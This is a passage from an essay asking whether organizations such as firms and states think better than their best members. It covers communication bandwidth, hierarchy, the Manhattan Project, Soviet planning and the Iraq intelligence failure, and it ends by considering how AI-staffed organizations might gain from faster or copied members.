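### More researchers for each advance

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a larger research workforce had not made discoveries much faster, which suggests that adding minds does not reliably add insight. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

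Miles's model has a similar shape, since raising the best idea from 150 to 165 takes ten times as many people. But commenters on *Superintelligence 5* offered other explanations. One blamed the scientific community's limited ability to notice and spread good work. Another, who had researched graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought that scientists had used up the easy problems. The first experiments required little more than placing a sheet on a surface and attaching wires. Later ones required several precisely aligned layers and were far harder.

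If the second explanation is right and each discovery leaves a harder problem behind, falling output per researcher does not mean that large groups think badly. The graphene researcher doubted that progress would continue at its present rate if science shrank to its size in the 1700s.

### Thoughts that outlast a thinker

A defender of Hillis could answer the ceiling argument by pointing out that more than one person can develop a line of thought. Writing lets one person start where another stopped, even if they never meet, so the thinking can go further than any one mind could take it.

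The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a serial task that several people carried out in turn. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample to the theorem would produce a very strange curve. Jean-Pierre Serre made the suggestion precise, and in 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved the link that it needed. Andrew Wiles then worked on the remaining problem for years and completed the proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

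Passing a solution from person to person does not always work better than having people work separately. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared people who improved one solution in turn with people who worked separately and kept the best result. The chains did better on smooth problems, where a series of small improvements leads to the best answer, while separate solvers did better on rugged problems, where small improvements lead to dead ends. A chain could also lose a good solution, because only the last person's result counted. Written science partly avoids this problem, since a failed attempt to improve on a paper does not erase it.

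Problems that need original insight are probably closer to the rugged kind. A field can benefit from both methods if many people start separately and others then extend whichever approach works.

Long chains of thought are mostly the work of science as a whole rather than of a single corporation or state. Their results also make individuals more capable. Wiles could read Ribet's proof, so if the best member has the same information as the group, that person starts with most of what earlier generations achieved. The group's advantage is how much further it can go from there than that person can.

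Some person must still be able to understand each step of an argument. People can build a longer argument by passing work on to one another, but this does not let them reach a thought that no human is able to have, just as a hundred people with amusia cannot hear a tune by listening in turn. On this evidence, organizations can exceed their best members even at original work, but they do not have quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

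Length also makes work harder to continue, because the next person has to learn what came before. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages, most of them published between 1955 and 2004. Few people have ever understood all of it, and as the experts grew older, some began writing a shorter version so that younger mathematicians could take it over.

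## How much members can tell one another

A mathematician who takes over part of a 10,000-page proof has to read it, since nobody can copy an understanding of it from one head to another. This may be a general reason why organizations cannot think as one mind. Arbital contrasts hiring more people, who must communicate "across verbal barriers", with enlarging a single mind, which might solve problems that need one big brain with high internal bandwidth (the amount of information its parts can exchange in a given time).

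Letting members exchange thoughts much faster would make an organization far more intelligent if low bandwidth is the main obstacle, but it would make little difference if the main obstacle is dishonesty or a shortage of attention.

### Rates of speech and thought

Researchers measure information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and five bits identify one of 32 (2⁵) equally likely options.

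For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading 15 texts aloud in 17 languages. They estimated how much information a syllable carries by how hard it is to predict from the previous syllable of the same word. A Vietnamese syllable carries 8.0 bits on average and a Basque one 4.8, but people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. Speech conveyed about 39 bits a second on average.

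This figure leaves out most of the context that helps a listener guess what comes next. "Protein" is a rare word, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about why people should eat more fish. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from roughly the previous half-minute of talk. With that context included, the average rate in real, casual English conversations fell to about 13 bits a second, though some moments carry much more.

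Thinking may be no faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour of almost every kind runs at about 10 bits a second. They count only the choices that matter to the task, so they count which keys a typist presses but not how hard. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. They apply the same method to tasks that need little movement. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying its arrangement from about 2⁶⁵ possibilities takes 65 bits of information, which works out to 11.8 bits a second.

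| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing random binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, with most context ignored | 39 |

*Estimates collected by Zheng and Meister.*

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the measurements all come from behaviour, so people might have a faster inner stream of plans that never shows, though nobody knows how large it is.

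The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure its importance. A shout of "Fire!" carries few bits but can empty a building. As Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a great deal when both people share a language, a history and a situation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes experiments in which partners repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figure. At first they needed a long description of someone skating with both arms out in front, but later "the ice skater" was enough. Colleagues who have worked together for years can therefore tell each other more in a minute than strangers can.

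Members may also agree less than they think on what words mean. According to the same review, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others meant the same thing. Words like "urgent" and "finished" probably vary at least as much between departments.

If people think deliberately at about 10 bits a second and converse at about 13, two colleagues can exchange deliberate thoughts roughly as fast as they have them. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that someone with a brain implant would communicate with a computer no faster than by telephone. This seriously weakens the bandwidth explanation, at least for two people.

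One person produces only about 10 bits of information a second. This is less of a problem for a thousand people, who together produce about 10,000. But each of them can follow only one conversation at a time, so each hears almost nothing of what the others think.

### The two halves of one brain

The usual comparison is with the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards, a patient may be unable to name an object shown only to the right half of the brain, because the left half usually controls speech.

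According to *The Astroglia Syncytial Theory of Consciousness*, the corpus callosum has over 200 million fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits a second. At that rate, the fibres would together carry about 2 billion bits a second, about 50 million times the rate Coupé and colleagues measured for speech.

That ratio is very rough. The multiplication assumes that every fibre carries different information, but many probably carry some of the same information. The ratio also compares unlike things, because the figure for neurons includes every distinguishable signal, while the figure for behaviour includes only choices that affect a task. By these measures, one neuron transmits as much information as a whole person, but that doesn't mean the neuron is as intelligent.

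The brain may not need the full capacity of the corpus callosum. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of it intact. On tests that normally reveal a separation between the two halves of the brain, he did as well as people who had never had the operation. If the remnant held 1 per cent of the fibres, it could carry 20 million bits a second by the same calculation, about 500,000 times the rate of speech. BT's case suggests that the two halves can work as one with far less than the full connection, but it is not evidence that a connection as slow as speech would be enough.

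The kind of information involved is a better reason to take the comparison seriously. The halves of a brain can exchange sights, sounds and half-formed judgments, while colleagues mostly exchange conclusions. An experienced mechanic can tell an apprentice that an engine sounds wrong, but cannot pass on the memory of ten thousand engines behind that judgment. Low bandwidth between people is a handicap when they try to share tacit knowledge of this kind.

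### How hierarchy saves messages

Nobody can listen to everyone, so organizations restrict who reports to whom. In a firm of 1,000 people where everyone but the head has one boss, there are 999 reporting lines, compared with nearly 500,000 possible pairs of members.

The economist Roy Radner showed in 1993 how much time a group can save by dividing up a calculation. If 1,024 shops report their daily takings, and a clerk needs one minute to read a number and add it to a running total, one clerk would take about 17 hours to add them all. With 512 clerks reading two reports each, all the reports are read in two minutes. Half of the clerks then each add another clerk's subtotal to their own, which takes one more minute and leaves 256 subtotals. After nine of these rounds, 11 minutes from the start, one clerk has the grand total.

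Reporting time in Radner's model therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Doubling both the shops and the clerks adds one minute. Saving the last few minutes takes many clerks, though. A team of 64 would need 22 minutes, so the other 448 clerks save only 11 minutes.

The saving depends on two totals combining into one that is no longer than either. Explanations do not combine this way. If 1,024 shop managers each have a different reason for poor sales, somebody has to read them all or lose most of the detail.

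Luis Garicano, another economist, offered a model in 2000 for work that can't be reduced to addition. Workers solve the common problems and pass the hard ones up. For example, if workers meet 1,000 problems a day and solve 800, and supervisors solve 160 of the remaining 200, an expert gets 40. If each problem takes ten minutes to hear and answer, the expert is busy for 6.7 hours. Without the lower levels, the expert would need 167 hours to handle one day's problems.

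But this only works if people know which problems they cannot solve. A worker who believes a wrong answer will not ask for help. The engineers behind Apollo 1's cabin each had a sensible solution to their own problem, so they had little reason to pass the problem upward.

### Loss between levels

Messages also change as they pass through a hierarchy. In a 1967 article on the size of firms, the economist Oliver Williamson argued that top managers lose control as they add levels, because people at each level distort the information they pass on. He cited an experiment in which people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, until the owl became a cat.

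If each level passes on 90 per cent of what matters, *n* levels pass on 0.9ⁿ of it. That is 73 per cent for three levels, 53 per cent for six and 35 per cent for ten. The 90 per cent figure is an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. At 95 per cent, six levels would pass on 74 per cent.

Removing levels of management only partly solves the problem. With eight subordinates per manager, six levels of reporting can connect a chief executive to about 262,000 people at the bottom. If managers pass on 90 per cent of what matters at each level, 53 per cent of it survives all six. With 23 subordinates per manager, four levels are enough, and 66 per cent survives at the same rate. But each manager then has about a third as much time for each subordinate. If hurried managers pass on only 80 per cent at each level, 41 per cent survives, which is less than with six levels.

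A second route helps more. If a fact has a 53 per cent chance of reaching the top through the normal chain and an independent 53 per cent chance through an inspector's chain, it has a 78 per cent chance of arriving by at least one. In practice, the two chains rarely fail independently, because a fact that embarrasses a manager may also embarrass the inspector.

### Who may talk to whom

In 1951, the psychologist Harold Leavitt tested how groups performed when he varied which members could write to each other. He seated students in groups of five, separated by partitions, and gave each student a card with several symbols. They passed notes through slots to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. In the "wheel", four people could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the "circle", each person could write to two neighbours. The wheel groups were faster than the circle groups. The circle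 groups sent the most messages and made the most mistakes, but their members enjoyed the task more.

The circle did worse than the wheel because its members had to work out who should send what to whom, which the wheel's layout settled in advance. Narrow channels were not the cause. If everyone can write one note a minute and read several at once, a well-organized circle could finish in three minutes. The wheel needs at least five, one for the reports to reach the centre and four for the centre to answer each person.

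Leavitt's problem was also very simple. When Marvin Shaw reviewed later experiments in 1964, he found that groups without a centre were usually faster on complicated problems. He thought the person in the centre of a wheel became overloaded, which would make that person's attention the scarce resource.

More communication can make a group's best answers worse. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer reported in 2018 on groups of three who had to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people could see their partners' routes all the time, some never could, and some could only at intervals. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes, but those groups found the best possible route less often than people who worked separately. Groups with occasional contact had the higher average and also found the best route more often. A constant, brain-like connection between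 members might therefore work badly for some problems, because everyone would settle on the same idea too soon.

### Time spent communicating

Organizations spend a lot of time on communication. Microsoft reported in 2023 that people using its office software spent 57 per cent of their time in it on meetings, email and chat, and 43 per cent on creating things such as documents and spreadsheets. These figures leave out work done away from the software. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria followed 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each and found in 2018 that the executives spent 72 per cent of their working time in meetings.

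An hour-long meeting of ten people uses ten hours of staff time. At 13 bits a second, it conveys about 47,000 bits to each listener, or 6 kilobytes. The same words would take about 40 minutes to read, assuming typical speeds of 160 words a minute for presentations and 238 for reading. Companies could therefore save a third of the time by sending a transcript. Many still hold meetings, which suggests that people also want to ask questions, win others over or make colleagues commit to a decision in public.

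### Rival explanations

People often have reasons to hide or distort what they know. The day before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed. The engineers' objection could have been passed on in a few words, so more bandwidth would not have helped.

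Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such conflicts mathematically in 1982. In a simple version of their model, a division needs a budget of between 0 and 100 million dollars, with every amount equally likely. Only the division's head knows the right figure, and he wants 10 million more than that. Head office knows his bias but cannot check what he says. He can credibly tell head office only whether the need is above or below 30 million, and it then grants 65 or 15 million accordingly. If the true need is exactly 30 million, he wants 40 million, and both budgets miss that by 25 million, so he has no reason to lie. He would be tempted to exaggerate in any more precise report. His message therefore carries less than one bit of information, however long it is.

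Attention can run out even when everyone is honest. If each of 1,000 employees sent everyone else a 300-word note every day, each would need about 21 hours a day to read them. Email has made such notes much easier to send without giving anyone more time to read them. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention.

A company may also need less communication than its size suggests. When the parts of a job interact weakly, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, limited bandwidth between the people working on them does little harm. Bandwidth matters most for work that people cannot divide this way, such as choosing the overall concept for an aircraft.

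### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to widen the channel and change nothing else. Alphonse Chapanis and colleagues did roughly this in 1972, when they gave pairs of people practical problems in which one partner had information the other needed. Pairs who could speak finished about twice as fast as pairs who had to write or type. Letting them see each other as well made little difference, although sight adds a lot of raw information. This suggests that bandwidth limited the pairs who wrote or typed but was largely no longer a constraint once they could speak.

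Experiments on hidden profiles support this. Stasser and Titus's groups had only 48 facts to share, which members could have said aloud in about three minutes at ten words per fact, yet most groups still chose the wrong candidate. Paying for the right answer did not solve the problem, so bad incentives were not the main cause either. The remaining explanations are memory, attention and the habit of discussing what everyone already knows.

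Evidence from firms shows that ease of communication affects how they are organized. Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and two colleagues found in 2014 that manufacturers with internal computer networks, which make it easier to ask for help, tended to give their workers less freedom to decide. Manufacturers whose software gave staff better information tended to give them more freedom. These findings fit Garicano's model but do not show whether the decisions improved.

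A stronger test would assign similar teams to the same problem and vary one condition at a time. Researchers could change the connection speed, the number of messages each person receives, whether pay depends on the team's result, and how the job is split. When they raised the speed, they would have to cap the number of messages, because a faster connection normally brings more messages and the extra reading could hide any benefit. They would also need problems that depend on tacit knowledge, which is the hardest kind to convey by talking. Tests with human teams are limited to the speed at which people can speak, listen and read, but AI systems that share memory directly could exchange information faster.

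On present evidence, low bandwidth keeps a group of people from pooling their perceptions and experience the way the halves of a brain can. But in most of the documented failures, somebody could have passed on the decisive fact in a few seconds, so low bandwidth does not explain those failures.

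## States as thinking systems

States have several advantages over firms. The largest have hundreds of millions of members, many last for centuries, and all of them can compel people. A tax office, for example, can punish people who refuse to report their income, whereas a firm has to ask its customers what they earn. These advantages make states powerful, but whether they also make states intelligent depends on how well states gather information, plan and decide.

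### Runciman's comparison

In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to have superhuman powers, and as forerunners of AI. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, Gopnik credited Runciman with much the same argument as Hillis's.

Runciman separates a group's ability to act from its ability to think. The migrant labourers who built Qatar's World Cup stadiums supplied collective strength but had little say in the work, while a group of mathematicians can solve a problem together without physical effort. Runciman draws on Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which called the state an "artificial man" made of people. He concludes that a state has "superagency", the ability to make things happen on a superhuman scale, but is "no smarter than the rest of us".

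Hobbes, who wrote just after the English Civil War, thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He wanted a state that would keep working even under a foolish monarch.

Much of Runciman's verdict is an explanation of Hobbes's ideas, which predate modern statistical offices and intelligence agencies. Runciman also grants that groups can know things that individuals do not. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Handover*, he describes states as handling data and decisions that individuals could not. His verdict therefore needs checking against what states have done.

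### How a state learns about its land and people

In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban urged Louis XIV to hold an annual census, so that the king could review the condition of his realm in an hour without leaving his office. Few rulers of the time could have done this. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the political scientist James Scott explains that early states knew very little about their subjects. Units such as the bushel varied from place to place, and until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname.

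Local names work well for local people. In Connecticut, residents of Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road. But several other towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name for it, Route 77.

Florence tried to record every household's names, wealth, land and ages in 1427. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott considers the survey a failure, largely because people knew it was meant to tax and conscript them and were slow to cooperate.

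In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott uses German forestry to show what such simplification can achieve and what it can miss. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests held. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and they marked every tree with the matching nail. If they set out with 1,000 nails of one colour and returned with 640, the plot had 360 trees of that size. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters scaled the results up to the whole forest.

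No woodsman could have made that estimate from experience. But the tables left out everything that brought the state no revenue, including fodder, fruit, medicines, insects and undergrowth.

Foresters then replanted the forests to suit the tables, often with Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows. The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, grew so well that other countries copied the method. Later generations of pure spruce produced 20 to 30 per cent less. Clearing dead wood and undergrowth had harmed the soil, and the uniform stands were more vulnerable to pests and storms.

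The foresters made two different mistakes. Peasants could see at once that they had lost grazing, food and medicines, so on those points the state ignored what many of its subjects knew. The damage to the soil took about a century to become clear and nobody understood it beforehand, so it isn't evidence that the state thought worse than its members.

Scott chose his cases as warnings, and he thinks large companies simplify in the same way. In a reply for Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong pointed out that people the state cannot see are at the mercy of local strongmen. His example is Flavius Apion, a sixth-century landlord whose private soldiers beat tenants who displeased him. But better records might not have helped the tenants, because Apion also headed the emperor Justinian's bureaucracy.

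### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is perhaps the best example of a state solving a hard problem quickly. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States tested a bomb 31 months later.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that the workforce peaked at 125,310. He estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, because so many left and had to be replaced. The government could conscript soldiers, but it struggled to keep construction workers. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, they left at a rate of 20 per cent a month, and three resigned for every one dismissed.

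Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion. About 4 per cent of this, $74 million, went to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Most of the money paid for building and running factories, which engineers also had to design. Los Alamos had 6,000 residents by 1945, compared with about 75,000 at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

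The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know which methods would work, so they paid for several at once. A bomb needed either plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium-235 by 1941, and that the project eventually used three. The leaders also skipped pilot plants and went straight from research to full-scale production because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

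If each method has an independent 40 per cent chance of working in time, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 78 per cent. A fourth method raises that chance to 87 per cent, and a fifth to 92 per cent. As Lenfle notes, researchers at the RAND Corporation later concluded that attempts beyond three or four added little.

Lenfle argues that managers who try several methods need not pick a winner. At Oak Ridge, none of the three plants produced enough bomb-grade uranium in time on its own, so engineers passed the uranium through all of them, enriching it further at each. Los Alamos also benefited from studying more than one method. Its scientists first planned to fire two pieces of plutonium together in a gun, but found in 1944 that plutonium from reactors would go off too early. They turned to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium. A small group under the physicist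 Seth Neddermeyer had already begun to study it.

As with Apollo, no individual could have done all this by the same deadline. But private firms did much of the work, including the chemical company DuPont, which built Hanford. The state mainly added the willingness to spend nearly $2 billion on methods that might all have failed, which fits Runciman's view that states excel at acting.

The state was also mistaken about its reason for hurrying. Germany had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb, but American officials did not establish this until late 1944.

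### Planning the Soviet economy

The Soviet Union tried to plan a whole economy, which Hayek thought could not be done well without market prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered linear programming, a way to find the best plan when outputs are proportional to inputs. According to *Programming the USSR*, he imagined applying it to the entire country.

For example, a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 180 metres of cloth. A coat takes 2 hours and 2 metres, and a blanket takes 1 hour and 3 metres. If the planner values a coat at 3 points and a blanket at 2, the best plan is 30 coats and 40 blankets, worth 170 points. If the planner instead values a coat at 5 points, the best plan is 50 coats and no blankets.

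The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long a computer would need to do this for every product in the country. With the best methods he knew of, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of constraints and *ε* is the error that planners will accept. If *m* grows in step with *n*, the work grows as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

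The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Software in 2012 could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

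Allowing an error in the plan of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the computing time, because the time depends on the logarithm of the error. Splitting the problem saves much more time. A thousand separate problems of 12 million variables would take a second each, or about 17 minutes in total. But the parts of an economy compete for the same workers and materials, so someone still has to coordinate them. Shalizi observed that each part would then resemble a firm, and the coordination would resemble a market.

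Faster computers alone would not have changed his conclusion much. He suggested that his one-second assumption might come true in about a decade. If it did, and computer speeds have since doubled every 18 months to two years, the plan would still take 150 to 250 years to compute on 2026 computers.

New methods matter more. *D-PDLP* (2026) explains that the methods behind Shalizi's formula are hard to split among many processors. "First-order" methods start with a rough plan and improve it over many rounds of simple multiplication, which graphics chips can do in parallel. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports that modern problems sometimes have billions of variables and constraints. If each of the 12 billion goods needs ten inputs, each round uses 120 billion numbers twice. A cluster of chips that manages a trillion useful multiplications a second would finish a round in about a quarter of a second. A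 hundred thousand rounds would take under seven hours, and ten million about four weeks.

Nobody can say how many rounds a real economy would need. First-order methods also had a reputation for imprecise answers, although *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results in practice. Real production is often not proportional, which is a harder problem. A flight costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, and Shalizi notes that no general method handles such fixed costs well at large scale. Still, 1,000 years is no longer a safe estimate even for the simplified problem he posed.

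The computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* that planners could calculate how to allocate resources suitably. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi replied that Cockshott's quick method only adds up the resources a chosen plan requires. In the workshop example, it would calculate that 30 coats and 40 blankets need 100 hours and 180 metres, but it would not work out how many of each to make.

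### False reports and disputed goals

Computing time cannot be the main reason Soviet planning failed, because planners never came close to calculating an optimal plan. Critics of explanations based on computing often object that planners had bad information and no agreed goal, and Shalizi himself raised both problems.

Managers had good reason to understate what they could produce, because a high figure might raise their targets. If the workshop's manager reports 80 hours of labour instead of 100, the computer will recommend 15 coats and 50 blankets. That plan is worth 145 points, 15 per cent less than the best one, even though the computer's arithmetic is correct. Officials also exaggerated output. In the Uzbek cotton scandal of the 1980s, investigators found that the state had spent years paying for cotton that nobody had grown. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) mentions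 a Soviet researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data.

Even with honest reports, a national planner would still have to choose a goal. The workshop's best plan changed completely when coats became more valuable, and a national planner would have to assign values to billions of goods. Shalizi argued that no person could do this without making up most of the values, and that citizens would disagree about the rest.

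The objection is right about the history, and the recent methods strengthen it, because a faster computer cannot correct a false report or settle what people want. But if we compare a state with its best individual member, the Soviet failure counts only partly against states. No individual could have planned the economy better, but on many particular facts, planners relied on figures that factory managers knew to be false.

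### Iraq's aluminium tubes

A state can also reject a correct answer that it has in writing. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly assessed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

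Much of the nuclear case rested on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes suited rockets better, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Iraq already used similar tubes in its rockets. The assessment included the specialists' objection but adopted the majority's view. Inspectors later concluded that the specialists had been right.

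On this question the state did worse than its best-informed officials. The document included the dissent, so it had not been lost between levels. But it was not obvious whom to believe, because no agency was right about everything. The commission found that the Army's specialists in conventional weapons had wrongly judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets. The Department of Energy accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the State Department's bureau did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

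Agreement among the intelligence agencies was weaker evidence than it looked, because agencies that relied on the same source were not making independent judgments. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

Governments set up inquiries after disasters and rarely after successes, so one inquiry cannot show how often states misjudge. Forecasting tournaments are better evidence of average accuracy. The Iraq case does show that a state with enormous resources can fail to use knowledge it already has, much as small groups do in experiments.

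### Landemore and Brennan on democracy

A small circle of officials produced the Iraq assessment. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that decisions are generally better when many people take part than when a few decide, because people from different backgrounds notice different things and nobody knows beforehand whose perspective a problem will need. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum can explain how people use a switchblade. Her argument relies partly on Hong and Page's work on diverse problem solvers. A majority vote after discussion then allows individual mistakes to cancel out.

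The philosopher Jason Brennan replied in *Against Democracy* (2016) that real voters do not meet these conditions. One vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to study the issues. He also cites evidence that voters' mistakes lean in the same direction. Hong and Page's solvers, by contrast, always recognize an improvement when they find one. Romaniega, who criticized Hong and Page's theorem, also criticized Landemore's use of it.

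Brennan's objection is stronger against mass elections than against juries or assemblies, whose members hear evidence and question one another. Landemore can answer that experts share mistakes too, as the intelligence agencies did. But a larger group gains little if its members rely on the same reports. Congress authorized the use of force against Iraq in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members had many reasons for their votes, but the legislature did not correct the agencies' mistake.

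Landemore compares democracy with rule by a few, and Brennan compares it with systems that give knowledgeable people more say. Neither comparison tests whether a democracy decides better than its best-informed citizen would. Landemore could be right that many people decide better than a small elite even if one citizen would decide better still, because voters may have no reliable way to identify that person in advance.

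## What an organization staffed by AI could add in principle

In an AI-staffed organization, AI systems do most of the thinking work that employees now do. Voters may be unable to tell in advance which citizen would decide best, but the managers of such an organization could test a thousand versions of an AI worker on the same problems. They could then copy the best version into every post, which no corporation or state can do with people.

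Writers on this subject usually assume AI systems that can do almost any job as well as a skilled person. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that lists ten advantages such systems would have over biological minds. Some would make each member of an organization faster or better, and others would change how members work together. These arguments are based on what software makes possible, since nobody has yet run a large company staffed by such systems.

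### Faster members

Hiring more people shortens only the work that people can divide, whereas faster members also shorten serial work. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 60 of thinking that several members could share, 30 of serial thinking, and 10 of waiting for experiments or approvals. More people could shorten only the 60 days of shared thinking, while faster members could also shorten the 30 days of serial thinking.

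| Change | Shareable thinking | Serial thinking | Waiting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 times as many members | 1.2 | 30 | 10 | 41.2 |
| Members 50 times as fast | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Members 50 times as fast, half the waiting | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 6.8 |

The whole project runs about 8.5 times as fast if its members think 50 times as fast, but only 2.4 times as fast if it has 50 times as many members at ordinary speed.

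After that, most of the remaining time is spent waiting. Infinitely fast members would save only another 1.8 days, because the ten days of waiting would remain, while halving the waiting would save five. Fast members might halve it themselves by analysing each result so thoroughly that they need half as many experiments. But no amount of thought would have made volunteers' immune systems respond sooner to a Covid-19 vaccine.

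Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in an essay that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and extra intelligence may do equally little for a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow.

The argument that AI members could think much faster than people starts from hardware. By Bostrom's figures, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor completes 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. An AI system would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because one thought may take a computer an enormous number of steps. A large language model, for example, performs billions of multiplications to produce one word.

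Computers have also improved lately more by doing many things at once than by doing each thing faster. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggested that such hardware could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once even if it didn't think faster. He also pointed out that even a small gain in speed adds up, since a mind 10 per cent faster gains more than a month every year.

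Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress allow for bottlenecks. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast about an invented company, OpenBrain, describes 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up OpenBrain's research on algorithms only about 50 times, because the company lacks the computing power to run all their experiments. These numbers are guesses that illustrate the bottleneck but are not evidence of its size. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that faster researchers should help somewhat even when more researchers would not.

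### Better members

Copying a model does not raise the limit of what it can understand. If a model cannot follow a proof, a million copies of it will not either. Copies can still produce different ideas, because language models usually generate text partly at random, but the ideas may be very similar.

Robert Miles's model of idea generation shows how much similarity between copies limits the benefit of adding more of them. When ideas average 100 and vary independently, the best of a thousand scores about 165. If the quality of the copies' ideas is correlated at 0.9, the best of a thousand scores only about 120, even if the organization always recognizes the best idea. A single copy of a new AI model whose ideas average 120 would match that on average, and a thousand equally similar copies of the new model would reach about 140.

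An AI-staffed organization could install a new model in every position on the same day. Companies have no equivalent. As Arbital points out, they consist almost entirely of people and cannot improve the basic processes by which people think. Their attempts to improve how the organization thinks tend to produce more bureaucracy instead.

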